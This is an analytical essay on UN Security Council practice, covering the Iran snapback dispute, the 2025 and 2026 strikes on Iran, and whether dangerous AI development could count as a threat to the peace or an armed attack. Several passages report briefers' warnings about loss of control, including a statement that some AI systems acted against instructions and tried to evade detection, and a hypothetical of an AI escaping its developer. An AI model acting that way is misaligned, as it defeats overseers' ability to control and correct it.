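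Six days later, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. He argued that Resolution 2231 lists the United States as a participant and that nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the fifteen members objected, including France and the United Kingdom, because the United States had announced two years earlier that it was "ceasing" its participation. The Council's president took no action and put no draft to a vote. The United States declared in September that the sanctions were back, but the UN Secretariat did not restore them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

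The objectors had the better argument, since a government can hardly use a right reserved for participants after it has left. The episode also exposed a weakness in snapback, because although no state could veto it, the other members and the Secretariat could refuse to accept that anyone had triggered it.

### The European attempt of 2025

By the summer of 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, although the deal allowed at most 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 percent. Iran had also restricted inspections after the attacks that June. On August 28 the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which were all still in the deal, told the Council that they believed Iran was in "significant non-performance", according to Security Council Report (2025).

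South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, introduced the draft that the procedure required on September 8 (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council voted on September 19. CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025) gives the result as four in favor, nine against and two abstentions. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the three Western permanent members did not need their vetoes to block it.

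Russia and China then proposed delaying the deadline by six months, until April 18, 2026. The Council rejected this on September 26, again by four votes to nine with two abstentions. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favor, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations record. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council afterward that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", RFE/RL (2025) reported. But the Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from September 27 and restored the UN's list of sanctioned people and companies.

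### Did Resolution 2231 expire?

Russia and China say the European notification was invalid and snapback never happened. In their view, Resolution 2231 ended on schedule on October 18, 2025, and the Council has finished considering Iran's nuclear program. France, the United Kingdom and the United States answer that the sanctions returned three weeks earlier and remain binding. Both sides repeated these positions on June 9, 2026, at a meeting summarized in the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

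The argument about the expiry date depends entirely on whether the notification was valid. Paragraph 9 of Resolution 2231 provides that the October terminations "shall not occur" if the earlier sanctions have already returned. So if snapback restored those sanctions in September, the October terminations did not take effect.

Russia mainly objects that the Europeans did not first exhaust the deal's dispute process, in which a joint commission and then foreign ministers try to resolve a complaint. The Europeans opened that process in January 2020 but never completed it. This is a fair criticism, but Resolution 2231 requires only a notification from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance. Iran and Russia also argue that the Europeans broke the deal themselves, for example by keeping sanctions in 2023 that they had agreed to lift, and that a party that breaks an agreement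 cannot claim rights under it. Russia used this principle, which comes from the Namibia opinion, against the United States in 2020. It is less persuasive against governments that never left the deal and that blamed their own breach on much larger ones by Iran.

The Western reading is stronger, and most Council members accept it. But no court has ruled on it, and Russia and China, which is the main buyer of Iran's oil, act as if the sanctions did not exist.

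### Sanctions without monitors

In 2026 the dispute spread to the Council's ordinary business. Russia's delegate said in a meeting recorded by UN Transcripts that Russia and China had blocked the program of work for March because it included a briefing by the 1737 Committee, which oversees the Iran sanctions. On June 9 the two countries tried to stop another meeting on the committee but lost by eleven votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. They could not use their vetoes because the vote was procedural. Liberia's delegate warned against letting "procedural disagreement become a substitute for action" and proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions for the time being.

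By late August, Council members had gone eight months without agreeing on who would chair its committees that year, including the 1540 Committee. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, attributes the deadlock to the dispute over Iran sanctions.

On September 9 the IAEA's Board of Governors referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance, for the first time in twenty years. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favors pressure on Iran, reports 23 votes in favor, three against (China, Russia and Niger) and eight abstentions. Russia and China had voted for the 2006 referral. The new referral does not depend on Resolution 2231, so the Council could take it up even if Russia and China were right about its expiry. Any new sanctions would still need their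 consent.

A day after the referral, Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported a push to revive the 1737 Committee. According to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, the committee has no fixed term, but its panel of experts does. The panel's mandate under Resolution 1929, which snapback had restored, was due to end on September 26. The United States proposed renewing the mandate for a year.

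In the Council's September 17 vote, eleven members were in favor, Russia and China cast vetoes, and two members abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Euronews' *UN Security Council fails to adopt US-backed Iran sanctions resolution* (2026) names the two as Somalia and Pakistan. Resolution 2231 had protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the yearly renewal of the expert panel that would monitor them. Russia had earlier vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel.

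It is unclear how much monitoring the veto ended. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) implies that experts were already at work. But the American delegation said it would stop trying to establish the panel and concentrate on finding a chair for the committee and updating the sanctions list, so the panel may never have started work. Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). If the new body needed a Council resolution, Russia and China could veto that as well.

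### The strikes of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, hitting nuclear sites, missile facilities, commanders and nuclear scientists. On June 22 American aircraft and missiles struck the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, explained the attack in a letter sent to the Council with *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025). Sa'ar described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs. He wrote that Iran had secretly sped up its work on a bomb and planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He also cited past attacks, including the hundreds of missiles that Iran fired at Israel in April and October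 2024, and Iran's support for Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. Sa'ar claimed self-defense in substance, but he did not cite Article 51 or any Council resolution.

Sa'ar's central claim was that this was "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under the *Caroline* standard, a state may act when it has no time left before an attack, but Sa'ar was describing the time left before Iran had a weapon, which it might use years later or never. Israel could answer that waiting would be suicidal for such a small country because it could not defend itself once Iran had a weapon. This is a serious strategic argument, but Israel made the same argument about Osirak in 1981, and the Council rejected it.

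The United States cited Article 51. In the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (United Nations, 2025), US diplomat Dorothy Shea reported that her government had acted in collective self-defense of Israel and to protect US security. The aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Shea wrote that it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume Iran would leave a nuclear device unused. But she did not call an Iranian attack imminent, and referred to Iran's "potential development" of a weapon.

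Shea justified the strike partly by the threat to "international peace and security", and Sa'ar used almost the same phrase. Such a threat is a ground for Council action under Article 39, not for self-defense. The Council had not authorized the strikes, and neither government claimed that it had.

Iran invoked Article 51 to justify its missile attacks on Israel in the *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2025). According to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025), Iran cited Resolution 487 in a later complaint. The Council had condemned the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in that resolution. The precedent fits Iran's case only partly, because inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear material in 1981, whereas the IAEA had just found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran was still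 right on the legal point, because breaking a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack.

The Council held several emergency meetings in June 2025 and adopted nothing. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft that called for a ceasefire, but they never brought it to a vote.

### The war that began in February 2026

On February 26, 2026, American and Iranian negotiators finished a round of talks in Geneva and agreed to continue. On February 28, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighboring Gulf states.

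The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, reported the operation to the Council in the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026). Like Shea, he relied on Article 51 and the defense of Israel, but he added that the operation was "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. He listed Iranian acts going back to the seizure of the American embassy in 1979 and argued that any judgment about imminence had to take this history into account. He did not cite a Council resolution.

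Israel sent its own letter the same day. In it, as quoted in *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), Sa'ar wrote that Israel had to act at once because Iran's programs were close to a point after which "effective defensive intervention" could not succeed. This repeated the "last window" argument of the previous June. According to Meletis, Sa'ar also accused Iran of violating Resolution 2231, which he said required Iran to suspend nuclear work. Resolution 2231 was an odd choice, because it endorsed a deal that let Iran enrich uranium. The demand for a suspension came from the earlier resolutions, which snapback had restored. In either case, the Council decides how to respond when a state breaks one of its resolutions. Israel did not claim otherwise and used the violation only as further evidence of the danger.

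If the war of June 2025 never ended, the United States did not need a new or imminent armed attack to justify striking Iran in February. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, developed this argument in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), published on April 21, and called the operation "only the latest round" of an ongoing conflict.

Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters for the American government, objects that this confuses the law on how states must behave during an armed conflict, which applies whoever started the fighting, with the law on when a state may start using force. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, but that did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International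 Law"* adds that, under the law on wartime conduct, an armed conflict can begin with the capture of a single soldier, so the American theory would let a minor incident justify a full-scale war.

The American case also had little support in the facts. Trump had announced the war's "Official END" in June 2025, and Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between that ceasefire and February 2026. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024, but responding to those attacks in 2026 looks more like retaliation than defense. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice had found the American measures unnecessary after a delay of only months.

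Some lawyers defended the attack on the older ground that an Iranian strike was imminent. *Legal Position* (2026), by the Jerusalem Institute of Justice, an Israeli advocacy group, calls the operation lawful preemptive self-defense. But the director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on March 17 and wrote that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation". By April, Rubinstein no longer relied on imminence, according to Just Security's second article.

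### The Council and other governments respond

On the first day of the war, Iran's ambassador told the Council that the attack on Iran met "none of the criteria of lawful self-defense". According to Iran Watch, he said Iran would use its own right under Article 51 only against American bases and assets, not against its neighbors. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) argues that Iran's first strikes on Israeli military sites and American forces were self-defense because Iran had suffered a large armed attack. But Iran soon hit airports, energy plants and residential areas in the Gulf states, and Article 51 does not permit attacks on civilians.

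The Council responded only to those attacks. On March 11 it adopted Resolution 2817, which Bahrain had drafted, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution had 135 co-sponsors (The Online Citizen, *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan*, 2026). The Council affirmed the right of self-defense against Iran's "deplorable armed attacks" and determined that the attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan were a "serious threat to international peace and security" (UN Security Council, *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, 2026). The resolution did not mention the Israeli and American strikes. A rival Russian draft on the wider crisis failed, with four votes in favor, two against and nine abstentions (Mishra, *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*, 2026).

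The Council made this finding in an operative paragraph, but it did not cite Chapter VII or impose any measures. Its earlier sanctions resolutions on Iran's nuclear program had cited Chapter VII and imposed measures without making such a finding.

Bahrain then tried to add measures in its next draft, on the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran was attacking merchant ships. The draft would have let states use "all necessary means" under Chapter VII to keep the strait open. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes the draft's six revisions. China and Russia objected that it would legitimize force without clear limits, and France wanted to confine it to defensive action. Bahrain first removed the reference to Chapter VII and later the authorization itself, until the draft only "strongly" encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting ships. The draft still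 included the determination that Iran's actions were a threat to the peace. On April 7 eleven members voted in favor and Colombia and Pakistan abstained, but China and Russia vetoed the draft despite these changes.

Outside the Council, France, Germany and the United Kingdom responded to the original attack by calling on Iran to negotiate, and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful. Australia's prime minister supported the strikes as a way of keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon. Davit Khachatryan, an international lawyer, describes these reactions in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* and argues that they lend support to preventive war. His claim fits Australia's statement better than the European one, since governments often keep quiet about an ally's conduct without accepting its legal argument. Spain and,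 at first, the United Kingdom restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid taking part in a war they considered illegal.

### The Panel's rule after Iran

Israel and the United States broke the High-level Panel's rule that a state must go to the Council if the threat it faces is not imminent, although neither openly rejected the rule. In 2002 the Bush administration had called for a looser definition of imminence. In 2025 and 2026 the two governments said instead that the threat was already imminent, or that the war had never stopped. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state that defends its conduct by invoking an exception confirms the rule, even if the exception does not apply. By that reasoning the rule survives, but it restrains governments less and less if they can call almost any hostile program an imminent threat.

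Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* also argues that claims of international law's death are exaggerated. Other lawyers are looking for a different framework, and Just Security has published a discussion of two candidates. One is to call such a strike "illegal but legitimate", meaning that the state broke the law but had good moral reasons. The other is a "right to self-preservation", under which international law could not stop a state from protecting itself against a threat to its existence. The first does less damage to international law, because the state still has to admit a violation and answer for it. The second would let each government decide for itself when its survival is at stake, and both Israel and Iran could have claimed it in 2026.

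The Panel had reasoned that when a danger is not imminent, there is time to try other measures. Israel and the United States said that peaceful means were exhausted, but in June 2025 UN sanctions on Iran could still be restored without Russia or China being able to veto them. The Europeans began that process ten weeks later. In February 2026 the restored sanctions were five months old, and Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. Neither government had asked the Council to authorize force.

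The Council would not have authorized the strikes if asked. China and Russia would not even discuss Iran's nuclear program under the existing agenda item, and they later vetoed a draft resolution on Hormuz that no longer authorized any action. The Panel's rule depends on the Council being able to at least weigh the evidence, but in 2026 its members could not agree on whether Iran's nuclear program was still on the agenda. Supporters of the strikes can fairly say that the rule would leave Israel dependent on China and Russia, which had already decided to protect Iran.

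It is doubtful that force did better. The American strikes of June 2025 were meant to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and shortly before the second war US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not enriching. But at the Council meeting of September 17, 2026, after both campaigns, the British delegation said that Iran was accelerating its enrichment and keeping inspectors out.

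## Disease, climate change and AI before the Council, 2014 to 2026

Iran's nuclear program is a familiar kind of danger for the Security Council because it involves a named government and a possible weapon. Since 2014 the Council has also voted on resolutions about Ebola, COVID-19, climate change and nuclear weapons in space. Russia vetoed the resolutions on climate change and nuclear weapons in space. The Council has discussed AI since 2023 but has not adopted a resolution on it.

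### Two resolutions and two vetoes

| Subject | Wording | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola: Resolution 2177 (September 18, 2014) | The "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Adopted unanimously |
| COVID-19: Resolution 2532 (July 1, 2020) | The pandemic is "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Adopted unanimously |
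| Climate change: draft of December 13, 2021 | Climate change can worsen conflict and instability; no determination | 12 in favor; Russia (veto) and India against; China abstained |
| Weapons in space: draft of April 24, 2024 | States must obey the treaty ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and should not develop such weapons; no determination | 13 in favor; Russia (veto) against; China abstained |

In September 2014, when Ebola had killed about 2,600 people in West Africa, the Council adopted a resolution "determining" that the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. That verb and the language of Article 39 make this a determination, the Council's first about a disease, although the resolution did not cite Chapter VII. The Council gave no orders, but it called on countries to lift the travel and border restrictions they had placed on the region and urged them to send medical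 help.

In the preamble, the Council explained that the Ebola outbreak could reverse the progress of countries recovering from conflict and lead to unrest. So it based its finding on what the disease might do to a few fragile states, and did not suggest that epidemics in general threaten the peace. Brazil, not a Council member at the time, objected that Ebola was first of all a health emergency and a development problem.

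COVID-19 had killed more than half a million people by July 2020, yet the Council said only that it was "likely to endanger" international peace, which is weaker than calling it a threat to peace. The phrase comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Council demanded a ceasefire in the conflicts on its agenda and asked the parties for a humanitarian pause of at least ninety days. Agreement took more than three months, mainly because China wanted the text to mention the World Health Organization, which the United States was preparing to leave. France and Tunisia drafted the resolution, which did not mention the organization.

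Ireland and Niger proposed the climate draft, which had 113 co-sponsors. It would have asked the UN secretary-general to report on how climate change affects security and to consider those effects in preventing conflict. Russia objected that this would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India said the subject belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country has a say. India's concern is reasonable, since a few large emitters hold vetoes in the Council. But the draft would have imposed no limits on emissions, and the Council had already mentioned the effects of climate change in resolutions on particular regions, such as the Lake Chad basin.

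The United States and Japan proposed the space draft after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which Russia denied. Much of the draft repeated the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined. Russia complained that the draft covered only weapons of mass destruction. Russia and China proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, but it won only seven votes.

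Mild wording did not protect a draft from a veto. The Council adopted the strongest of these four texts without dissent, while the two that failed contained no determination. Wide support did not help either, since the climate draft had nearly as many co-sponsors as the Ebola resolution's roughly 130.

The outcome depended more on whether a permanent member expected to lose something. The Ebola resolution asked the permanent members only for help, and the three worst-affected governments wanted it. The COVID-19 resolution passed after its drafters removed the text that the United States and China disputed. The climate draft would have given the Council a lasting role in a subject that affects every economy, and the space draft was aimed at Russia. Four votes are a small sample, but the pattern is discouraging for any resolution on AI development, because American and Chinese companies build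 the leading systems.

### How AI reached the Council

China hosted an informal meeting on emerging technologies in 2021, and the United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on July 18, 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the 2023 meeting, according to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The United States convened the second meeting on December 19, 2024, and South Korea the third on September 24, 2025.

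Members have also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and cannot produce Council decisions. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a December 2023 meeting on AI and disinformation and an April 4, 2025 meeting on AI that Greece, France and South Korea organized.

On September 23, 2026, France brought the heads of three AI companies before the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

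The Council has no separate agenda item for AI. It held its first three formal meetings on the subject under the broad heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", and none was meant to produce a decision. According to the United Nations' *Open debate of the Security Council*, the aim in September 2025 was to let governments "exchange views on the evolving role of artificial intelligence".

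### What the permanent members want

The United States has reversed its position. In 2023 its delegate wanted the Council to discuss "when and how to take action" if governments or private groups misused AI to undermine peace. Secretary of State Antony Blinken went further at the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He said the Council had adapted to wars, terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it should now help to "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". No other permanent member has come so close to proposing that the Council use its binding powers on AI.

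Nine months later, under President Trump, the American delegate said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The delegate also said that fixating on "so-called 'existential risks'" endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Given this position, the United States might still let the Council respond to a particular attack, but it would probably not accept a general resolution like 1540.

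Russia has opposed a Council role throughout. In 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, called attempts to link AI in general with threats to peace "somewhat artificial". He had put the question to an AI system, and he told the Council that AI agreed with him. But the answer he read out supports the opposite view. It began with the statement that AI "can pose certain threats to international peace and security" and went on to discuss cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

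Polyanskiy also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. In December 2024 Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the Council was not "the appropriate platform" because AI is a global issue and most countries do not sit on the Council. Brazil made a similar point in 2023, warning members not to "overly securitize the topic" and calling the General Assembly the best place for a long-term discussion. In September 2026 Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international dialogue should proceed by consensus between governments. Brazil's argument is a good reason to let the Assembly write general rules, but not a reason for the Council to stay out of a dangerous case that needs a quick response.

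China wants the UN to have a strong role in governing AI but has suggested a modest one for the Council. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed that the Council study how AI affects conflicts and use AI to improve the UN's peace work. In 2024 China said the UN should be "the main channel for global AI governance". It has also complained at these meetings about rich countries that block others' technological development. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's September 2026 call for shared governance with the American rejection of international controls. The two positions do differ, but China's call does not mean it would accept Council limits on its own companies.

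Britain and France are the most supportive of a Council role, though neither has proposed binding measures. In 2023 the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said members were meeting because AI "will affect the work of the Council". By 2024 the British delegation was focusing on AI's uses in peacekeeping. That year France said the Council should keep considering AI in its existing work, such as monitoring sanctions.

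France and Britain made more ambitious proposals in September 2026, which the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that companies should not develop AI's capabilities faster than people learn to understand and control the risks. He wanted governments to agree on rules within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI. The British foreign secretary said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and that the companies were transparent. The Council could encourage such regulation, but other bodies would probably have to write it.

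### Loss of control and Article 39

Speakers at each of the Council's main meetings on AI have raised the risk of humans losing control of it. In 2023 Yi Zeng said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and suggested that the Council set up a working group. Zhang Jun said the world must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the pause button at critical moments". Mozambique said that some models already had abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control, and called for a treaty if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged.

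South Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, made the point most directly in December 2024, when he said that future dangers to international peace included both people misusing AI and "AI being out of human control". Loss of control corresponds closely to dangerous AI development, which doesn't require anyone to intend an attack.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had disagreed at the same meeting, saying there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk and that it could not "really reason or plan". He expected superintelligent systems within a decade or two, but said they would remain under human control. But in September 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions and not harm people.

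Bengio returned a year later as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. He said that some systems from leading companies had by then acted against their instructions and tried to evade detection (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). This gives reason to doubt LeCun's confidence, though it does not prove that people will lose control of stronger systems. Amodei also named two major risks, misuse and loss of control. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

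The briefers offered several remedies:

- Bengio called for licenses for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported, and for a shared system for reporting incidents.
- Altman wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's compliance.

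Of these remedies, the narrow agreement Amodei proposes is the closest to what the Council has already done. Resolution 1540 already covers part of it, because it requires every state to prohibit private groups from developing biological weapons by any means. None of the remedies requires the Council to find that AI development is itself a threat to the peace.

Nobody mentioned Article 39 at the 2023 or 2024 meeting. The presidents cited "rule 39", but that is only the procedural rule for inviting outside briefers. Neither the UN's summary of the first sitting in September 2025 nor Xinhua's reports on the September 2026 meeting mention any speaker raising the article.

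Some governments came close to the wording of Article 39. Gabon said in 2023 that AI without reliable regulation "can pose a genuine threat to international peace and security", and Switzerland wanted the Council to monitor "the threat it may pose". These remarks were political warnings, much like the Council's 1992 statement about economic and ecological instability, and no government asked the Council to determine that AI was a threat to the peace.

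### Statements and a closed dialogue

The Council as a body has said little about new technology. In October 2024, at Switzerland's initiative, it agreed on a presidential statement about science in general, promising to take scientific advances into account more systematically.

On December 31, 2025, four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI. Slovenia wrote it as its two-year term ended, and France, Denmark and Greece supported it. They pledged to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work on international peace, and said that states must use AI in accordance with international law. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the four took no position on AI governance, and attributes their careful wording to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it. The statement is not binding, and France was the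 only permanent member to join.

On September 2, 2026, the Council held a closed informal dialogue on how AI could help prevent and resolve conflicts. On September 11 it discussed how terrorists use AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense negotiations that included the wording on new technology. Members broadly share an aim on terrorism, so if they find it hard to agree on how to describe AI even there, they would find it much harder to agree on binding rules for developers.

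New York University's Center on International Cooperation reviewed this record in September 2026 in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*. The paper identifies five gaps, one of which is that the implications of AI for determinations under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Council also lacks regular access to technical expertise, does not consistently consider AI when dealing with particular countries, and has trouble establishing who is responsible for harm that AI helps to cause. The Center wants members to clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It does not expect a new Council body or agenda item, because the permanent members would have to agree and currently do not.

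The Center argues convincingly that the Council was designed to respond to identifiable actors and attributable conduct. That fits most of the Council's work, but the Council also responded to the Ebola outbreak, for which nobody was to blame, and in Resolution 1540 it acted against groups it could not name. The Center writes mainly about AI in conflicts, such as automated targeting and disinformation. The question of whether Article 39 covers the danger of a company losing control of an AI system in peacetime is even less developed.

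The same paper argues, more optimistically, that the Council's debates help form customary law because governments keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control". This is plausible for a narrow point like human control over nuclear weapons, which the American and Chinese presidents affirmed together in November 2024. It is much less plausible for limits on AI development, since the United States rejects international control and Russia wants each state to set its own rules.

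No member appears to have submitted a draft resolution on AI by early December 2026. The Center describes debates, statements and warnings from outside experts but no draft, and the reports on that autumn's meetings don't mention one either.

### The secretary-general's proposals

Guterres has asked for more than the Council has been willing to consider. In July 2023 he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. He also wanted governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning autonomous weapons that work without human control.

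He acknowledged that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material, because powerful models were already available to the public, private companies led the field, and AI tools could be moved around the world "while leaving very little trace". The last point counts against an agency that works like the IAEA, whose inspectors rely heavily on measuring physical material.

Governments have so far chosen a model closer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The AI panel can assess evidence but does not carry out inspections. The Council therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA reports that brought North Korea and Iran before it, and would have to rely on national intelligence, the companies or outside researchers for evidence.

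On November 23, 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The next day he told the Council, at a meeting on AI and drones, that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues. His deadline for a treaty on such weapons was then five weeks away. His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to persuade governments to agree on the wider framework.

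## Whether dangerous AI development fits the threat category

No government has asked the Security Council to determine that dangerous AI development is a threat to the peace. Some researchers propose that states deal with the danger themselves. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty that would let its members attack AI projects in other countries and treat the attacks as self-defense.

### The draft agreement's Article XII

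The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, published the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want governments to stop all work on superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to control such a system and that it could cause human extinction. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that inspects large groups of AI chips and bans the biggest training runs. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

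Article XII of the draft, on enforcement, cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the danger. A party with "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence, or was about to start, could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. Except in emergencies, the party would first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

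The draft also requires military action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and forbids using it as a pretext for regime change or taking territory. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The coalition's Executive Council would then review the action, but its first members would be the United States and China, which could end up reviewing their own strikes.

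Scher and colleagues argue that a government might wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit it, and that only a credible threat would deter such a government. If they are right about the danger, waiting for an attack would make little sense, because by then nobody could defend against it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise expect states to deter rival AI projects by threatening to disable them.

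### Building an AI system is not an armed attack

Training an AI system involves no use of force, so it cannot have the "scale and effects" that the *Nicaragua* judgment requires of an armed attack. Article XII also does not meet the looser standard that some lawyers accept for imminent attacks. In the draft, "imminently" describes when someone will start work on a system, which could be years before the system harms anyone. Israel's "last window" argument about Iran had the same flaw.

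The lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen reached a similar conclusion about the race between the United States and China. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they call China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defense. They were considering economic and military competition, not extinction. But self-defense under Article 51 depends on whether an attack occurs, and research does not become an attack because it might lead to extinction.

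Loss of control fits Article 51 even less well because there may be no attacker. In 2003 the International Court of Justice noted the lack of evidence that the mines in the Persian Gulf had been aimed specifically at the United States. If a company carelessly lets an AI system escape, its government has not aimed the system at anyone.

The case for self-defense is stronger once serious harm has begun. If an uncontrolled system in a foreign data center were shutting down power stations and hospitals, and the damage were comparable to that of a bombing, many lawyers would call it an armed attack. The United States and some other governments also claim a right to use force in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop private groups from attacking them, though many states reject this. Under that claimed right, a strike on the data center could be lawful if the host government could not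 stop the system. Article XII, however, would allow the strike before the system existed.

Some of the cyberattacks in Article XII might not need to be justified as self-defense under Article 51. Corn and Jensen argue that secretly corrupting the data used to train an AI system would probably not count as force. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced a government in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Seizing chips from another country or bombing a data center is harder to defend. During the 2026 war, Iran hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Just Security concluded that the bombardment of those countries "undeniably initiated an international armed conflict", and the Council called Iran's attacks on the Gulf states armed attacks. A government that bombed a data center under Article XII could therefore give the target state a right of self-defense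 against it.

Deterrence has a similar legal problem, because the Charter also bans threats of force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if using the threatened force would be unlawful. A government may threaten sanctions over a rival's AI project, but not an air strike that Article 51 would not allow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that the United States or China would go to war over the AI program of a rival with nuclear weapons.

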